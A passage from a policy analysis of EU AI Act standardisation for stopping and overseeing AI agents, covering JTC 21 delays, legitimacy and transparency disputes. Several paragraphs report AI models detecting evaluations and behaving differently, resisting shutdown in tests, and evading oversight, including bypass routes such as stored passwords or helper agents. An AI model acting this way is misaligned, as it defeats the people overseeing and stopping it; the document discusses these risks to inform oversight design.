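The same could happen with stopping. Doctors and engineers might agree on a tolerable amount of extra insulin, but few people would want a technical committee to decide how long a poor family can wait for aid. Machinery committees also set limits on acceptable risk, such as the minimum reliability of an emergency stop, but their task was easier because people broadly agreed on what counted as harm.

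**Harm that stopping does not undo.** Even a perfect halt leaves the 45 rejection emails in people's inboxes, and automatic compensation may not help. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs each use of a tool and looks for a compensating action when something fails. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects. That is wrong for an email tool, and dangerously so, because irreversible actions are the least likely to have a compensating action.

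Approval in advance can prevent such harm, which is a good reason for AESIA's recommendation, but it depends on people paying attention. Waghmare and Sufi applied an approval rule to recordings of 1,209 ordinary benchmark tasks in which an older model had acted as the agent. The rule would have required approval about 1.6 times per task, so someone overseeing 200 tasks a day would face more than 300 requests. According to Casper and colleagues, Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both warn of approval fatigue, in which users get so used to the requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often, so they may be shifting their attention rather than giving up oversight.

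**Tests may not predict use.** A button that passes its endurance test is essentially the same as the next thousand from the factory, but AI providers update their models frequently, and the data their systems encounter also changes. Bisconti and Galisai accept that one evaluation at launch is not enough and that repeating the full evaluation after every change may cost too much. They propose deciding in advance which changes require a new assessment.

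A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. *ShutdownMod* (2026) raises this concern about shutdown evaluations, partly because scenarios from existing benchmarks can end up in training data. Testing a stop that operates outside the model avoids much of this problem, because the tester can cut off the agent's access whether or not the model cooperates. The problem remains for a stop that relies on the model to obey an instruction, and for oversight that relies on the model to report problems honestly.

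### Nannini and colleagues on agents

In their April 2026 paper, Nannini and colleagues explain why instructions cannot guarantee that an agent will accept oversight. A language model's training data contains many examples of people and organisations evading supervision. Later training may also have rewarded the model, perhaps unintentionally, for evading it when that helped it score well on something else. Either could lead the agent to evade oversight even if its instructions clearly forbid this. They conclude that oversight has to include constraints outside the model.

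Tests show that models from several developers can be made to resist shutdown, which supports the concern. But according to *The Law of Stop*, the test scenarios are artificial and nobody knows how often this happens in real use.

Nannini and colleagues say that reviewing an action afterwards is not enough if the risk assessment shows it could do unacceptable, irreversible harm. The system then needs confirmation before the action, undo functions where feasible, and limits on its autonomy that the deployer can adjust. They do not claim that every action needs approval, because Article 14 requires oversight only as appropriate and proportionate.

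They also warn that holding up the whole system for each approval would tempt organisations to reduce oversight. They propose suspending only the steps that depend on the disputed one and letting the others continue. When the agent resumes, the system should recheck the suspended steps against current conditions. Suspending only some steps resembles the use of separate spans of control in a large machine installation, except that the boundaries change with each task. The recruitment agent can keep scheduling interviews if its rejection template is faulty, but not if its ranking is faulty, because the interviews depend on the ranking.

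Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents cannot lawfully go on the EU market if their behaviour drifts after sale in ways the provider cannot trace, because the provider then cannot show that an agent still behaves like the one it assessed. An agent may drift by combining its tools in ways that nobody anticipated, or by building up memories that gradually change what it does. Choosing among tools that the provider documented and tested is expected behaviour, not drift.

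They described this as the current legal position, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to December 2027. No court has tested the argument. It is persuasive for an agent whose changes are untraceable, but a provider can keep them traceable by restricting the agent's memory and tools.

The paper recommends taking regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and starting a new assessment if it departs too far. It acknowledges that nobody has yet published mature methods for evaluating drift in systems with several agents. This limits the optimistic case that Bisconti and Galisai make, and Bisconti is an author of both papers. A standard can require a provider to monitor drift, but it can't include a validated test until someone develops one.

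Drift is less of a problem for a stop that cuts off the agent's only route to its tools. Even if the agent finds a new way to combine email and calendar functions, the stop disables both. Testers have to confirm that there is no other route, such as a password the agent has stored or a helper agent running on another computer.

A standard could also limit the damage an agent can do before anyone reacts. Suppose the recruitment agent may send only 10 rejections an hour without approval, and a separate program enforces the limit. The fault that caused 45 wrongful rejections in 3 minutes would then cause at most 10 an hour until the overseer notices. A laboratory can test that limit without predicting what the model will do, although the committee writing the standard would still have to justify choosing 10.

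## Can the AI standards process deliver standards that are timely and trusted?

A provider can rely on a limit like this only if a committee puts it into a standard before the AI stop duty takes effect, in December 2027 for listed uses. People must also accept that a committee is the right body to decide. In October 2026 the Commission cited its first AI standard, which covers quality management, but it has not yet cited one on human oversight.

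### One standard in nearly three and a half years

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests AI standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | After a missed deadline, the Commission revises the request and asks for the standards by August 2025 |
| October 2025 | With the second deadline also missed, CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure |
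| January 2026 | The draft on quality management fails its enquiry vote |
| May to July 2026 | Drafts on logging and human oversight go to public enquiry |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk rules, and CEN and CENELEC adopt the quality management standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites that standard |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline last updated in October 2026, lists both missed deadlines and describes all the other standards as still under development. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by then.

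JTC 21 had a difficult start. It received its first request thirteen months before the EU adopted the AI Act, so it was drafting for a law that could still change. It also had less existing material to adopt. For machinery, CEN adopted ISO 13850 unchanged, but the European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, unsuitable for the AI Act because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore had to write its own standard on quality management.

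In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and structure, and how the drafts fitted together. A committee can add a missing test fairly quickly, but a dispute over which standard should cover what can hold up several drafts at once.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the two bodies responded to the delay in October 2025 by asking JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see each draft for final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without the usual formal vote. They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

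Under this shortcut, comments from a successful enquiry have to wait for the standard's next version. Suppose that during the enquiry on the oversight draft, a national standards body asks for a maximum halting time. If the draft passes and skips the formal vote, the published standard will not include that limit. Once the Commission cites the standard, providers can gain the presumption of conformity without meeting any such limit.

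The quality management standard, EN 18286, did not take the shortcut because its draft failed at enquiry. Its formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission cited it three months later, but cited the 2015 edition of EN ISO 13850 eight months after CEN approved it.

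EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI stop duty in Article 14 of the AI Act. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, says the presumption covers Article 17, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says the standard also addresses human oversight, but a provider still has to show separately that its system complies with Article 14.

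EN 18286 took twelve months from its enquiry draft to citation, even with a failed vote. If the oversight draft of July 2026 takes as long, the Commission will cite it in about July 2027, and providers will have a little over four months to adapt before the duty applies to listed uses. That may be optimistic, because methods for stopping AI systems are much less settled than quality management, where EN 18286 had established standards to draw on. Its enquiry draft has annexes comparing it with two of them.

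### Why late standards delayed the law

A provider can comply with the AI Act without a harmonised standard, so the EU could have let the high-risk rules apply in August 2026 as planned. But each provider would have had to decide for itself what evidence would show compliance. Bisconti and Galisai warn that assessors would have had to judge these different approaches with little basis for comparison.

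ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission's first proposal, on 19 November 2025, was to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards. Providers would then not have had to comply before they knew what authorities expected. But if a company on the committee wanted the rules to start later, it would have had a reason to slow the drafting, at least until any final cut-off date.

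The European Union instead set fixed dates in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties now start on those dates even if the standards are late again.

The delay also means more systems can be exempt from the stop duty, because providers have sixteen more months to put systems for listed uses on the market under the exemption for older designs.

### Was machinery any faster?

EN 418, the first European standard on emergency stops, appeared in 1992, two and a half to three and a half years after the EU adopted the Machinery Directive. The first standard from JTC 21, the AI committee, came 25 months after the EU adopted the AI Act. JTC 21 therefore does not look unusually slow, although it had a formal request before the law was final and has not finished all its work.

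The bigger difference was the time the law allowed:

| | Machinery Directive | AI Act, listed uses |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | June 1989 | June 2024 |
| Original start of the duties | January 1993 | August 2026 |
| Time between adoption and that start | About three and a half years | Just over two years |
| Later relief | Most machinery could follow old national rules until the end of 1994 | The start moves to December 2027 |

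After the postponement, AI providers have about the same three and a half years that machinery manufacturers originally had. The first timetable was very short for a field with few established standards.

Most machine-specific standards probably weren't ready in 1993. The official list had 655 of them in May 2016. If none had existed at the start of 1993, committees would have had to add an average of 28 a year to reach that number, without counting replacements. The component standard for latching emergency stop devices didn't come out until 1997. A proper comparison would need a count of the machinery standards cited by January 1993 and the date work on each began.

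Machinery law applied before all its standards were ready, and the 2023 Regulation is still due to apply in January 2027 even though some of its new standards are late. Machinery manufacturers can usually fall back on older standards or established practice, but AI providers have much less of either.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforming the whole standards system. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026), a Romanian news report, says the aim is to cut the average time to develop a European standard from about six years to four. The framework project that led to the oversight draft began in April 2024. It would finish in 2030 at the current average pace and in spring 2028 at the Commission's target pace, both after the AI stop duty begins. To finish before then, JTC 21 has to take less than the four years the Commission is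 aiming for.

The proposal would also let companies use some intermediate results to demonstrate conformity before a standard is complete. This could help an AI provider that needs to design a stop in 2027, but it would give legal weight to a text that experts are still correcting. The Parliament and the Council have not yet approved the reform, so it may come too late for the first AI standards.

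### Should a standards committee decide about rights?

*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) argues that the EU is using product safety tools to protect fundamental rights, a purpose they were not made for. Before the AI Act, no law had used harmonised standards and CE marking to show that a product respects fundamental rights. The 2012 Regulation on European standardisation mentions health, safety and the environment among the subjects of technical specifications, but not fundamental rights.

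Gornet and Maxwell conclude that a standard cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because whether a system violates them depends on the context and is ultimately for a judge to decide. A laboratory can't determine whether a recruitment system has discriminated against a particular applicant in the way it can measure how hard someone must push a button. They still think standards can encourage good practice.

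They also object to the private sector's role. Private bodies write the standards, and notified bodies, most of them private, check products against them, while the EU institutions only supervise and approve. Gornet and Maxwell cite the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who argued in 2021 that the real rule-making for AI would happen in standardisation, even though following the standards is voluntary.

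Industry is the largest stakeholder group in ISO, which supplies almost a third of CEN's publications. Industry's expertise is useful, but Gornet and Maxwell warn that companies can steer standards towards their own preferences. International committees may have less influence on AI standards than on machinery standards, because the Commission has rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the presumption of conformity.

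Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, says a few large companies dominate AI standardisation. In questions published with the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it complains that there are no meeting minutes or list of participants, and that confidentiality rules bind the experts. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients. It also wants access to minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests.

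The Commission argues convincingly that industry should take part, because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know the technology, and companies are the main users of the resulting standards. The emergency stop committees, for example, needed engineers who knew how contacts weld together. If the Commission applied the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, AI providers could not take part.

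That is a poor reason to keep affiliations secret, though, because experts could still take part if their employers were made public. On this point the Commission relies on the standards bodies' independence and business model. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal another participant's identity or employer without that person's consent.

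It is hard to tell who is right about corporate dominance. The Commission cites a survey that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the results are on a restricted platform, and the Commission has no official statistics of its own. An "independent" could also be a consultant with undisclosed corporate clients, which is what Corporate Europe Observatory worries about.

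A headcount also leaves out differences in time and money. The EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC for standardisation work on all subjects. The Commission admits that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for such groups to contribute. It also funds individual experts through StandICT.eu, which it says has paid over €7 million to more than 900 people working on digital standards. That averages a little under €8,000 each, enough to cover some meetings but not full-time work.

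These groups have substantial roles in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management. An ETUC representative chairs the inclusiveness group, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start and has welcomed the result as a stronger safeguard for consumers. This suggests that large companies did not write the standard only for themselves.

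CEN and CENELEC also point to this broad participation. They say that they consulted the publicly funded stakeholder groups about the October 2025 shortcut, that it is temporary, and that public enquiries remain open to everyone. But choosing the drafting group from "already-active experts" favours organisations that had the resources to take part earlier, and skipping the formal vote removes a chance to reject the final text.

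The objection about rights matters more for some stopping rules than for others. Engineers are well placed to specify how a halted system stays halted, or how to prevent an agent from overriding a stop command, but they have no special authority to decide how much evidence of bias should make an employer halt a recruitment tool. JTC 21 could leave such decisions to legislators and authorities, but the standard would give providers little help with the hardest part of the stop duty.

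### How two court rulings changed the status of standards

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute between an Irish builder and its supplier, the Court of Justice held that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law because of its legal effects. The ruling makes it harder to treat such standards as purely private documents, and it means the Court can interpret them. If an applicant and an employer disputed what a cited AI standard means by a "safe state transition", a national court could ask the Court of Justice to interpret the term.

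The ruling also describes the Commission as responsible for "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. The Commission says that, in response, it revised its template for standardisation requests, wrote guidance for its officials and began publishing citations in the Official Journal's legislation series. It also lists its Vademecum on standardisation as a result of the ruling, although that document dates from 2015, the year before the ruling.

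For the AI standards, seven officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. The Commission's own staff will do the final assessment, using a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should contain reproducible tests, so a clause that let providers choose any halting time might fail.

Another item on the checklist is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This could cause trouble for oversight, because the safe state of a public aid system depends on whether the office has enough staff to take over. A harmonised standard could require the software to export unfinished cases, but a rule on staffing would be difficult to fit into the checklist.

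The second ruling, *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), concerned access to harmonised standards. The Commission had refused two organisations' requests for copies, and the General Court had upheld the refusal. On appeal, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, because people must be free to see the law. The October 2026 reform proposal would write rules on access into legislation and create registers that make these standards easier to find.

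This could remove some of the cost of reading standards for a small manufacturer or AI provider, but it gives outsiders no say in what the standards contain. The Commission interprets the ruling as covering only cited standards, because a draft has no legal effect. It argues that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that it must therefore refuse requests for them unless there is an overriding public interest.

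On this reading, free access begins only once the text is final. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but they may have to buy the draft first. An enquiry also doesn't show which experts argued for a clause or why the committee rejected an alternative.

### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) announced an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in this work. In her opening letter of 26 September, Ombudswoman Anjinho (2025) sent the Commission a list of questions and asked to inspect documents.

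One question was how the Commission could disclaim responsibility for the process after *James Elliott*. In February 2026, the Commission replied that the complainant had quoted it incompletely. The Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and assessing the finished standards, but not for their technical content.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was only partly satisfied. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she credited the Commission with clarifying how it monitors JTC 21. However, she called the transparency questions "significant issues" because harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. She also noted that the Court in *Public.Resource.Org* left open whether the public interest might require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists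 of participants. The Commission's narrow reading is therefore possible, but the Court has not confirmed it.

Anjinho asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies. She went further on 27 November 2026, when the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request to the Commission about the conduct of the organisations developing the standards, as well as the Commission's own.

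The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply. But the Commission has some influence over CEN and CENELEC, because it funds part of their work and sets the terms of its standardisation requests. M/613 already requires them to report every six months on how they have involved smaller firms and societal groups. A future request could also require them to publish minutes, although they might refuse it. The October 2026 reform would add legal transparency duties.

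### Could the Commission write the stop rule itself?

If the standards process fails, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead. Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets two conditions for this. First, the standards bodies must have refused the Commission's request, missed its deadline, or delivered standards that did not follow the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. Second, there must be no cited standard that covers the requirement, and none expected within a reasonable period.

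CEN and CENELEC have clearly missed the deadline for the human oversight standard. But while their draft is still progressing, the Commission would struggle to argue that no standard is expected. It would have a better case if the draft stalled or the finished standard was too poor to cite.

In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. In the meantime it might issue guidance, which would help providers understand the stop duty but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

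Common specifications do give that presumption, and they can cover Article 14. The Commission could therefore set its own rules on restart, the priority of a stop command and halting times. A provider that chose another solution would have to justify it as at least equivalent.

This route would answer part of the complaint about legitimacy. The Commission would have to consult the AI Act's advisory forum and submit its text to a committee of member state representatives, so public authorities would take responsibility for the difficult choices. Commission officials would still need engineers to tell them what was feasible, and some of those engineers would presumably work for the companies whose influence critics want to limit.

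The engineering practice would still be missing if the Commission wrote the rules itself. It could specify a switch that cuts off an agent's tools, since such switches already exist, but it would have no better basis than JTC 21 for deciding how quickly every recruitment system must halt.

Common specifications are also temporary, because the Commission must repeal any that overlap with a harmonised standard once it cites that standard. If the Commission adopted a stop rule in 2027 and then cited a JTC 21 standard with a different rule in 2028, some providers would have to redesign their stops or justify the old ones. A short specification on restart and priority would be less likely to cause this than a detailed one, because JTC 21 would probably reach much the same rules.
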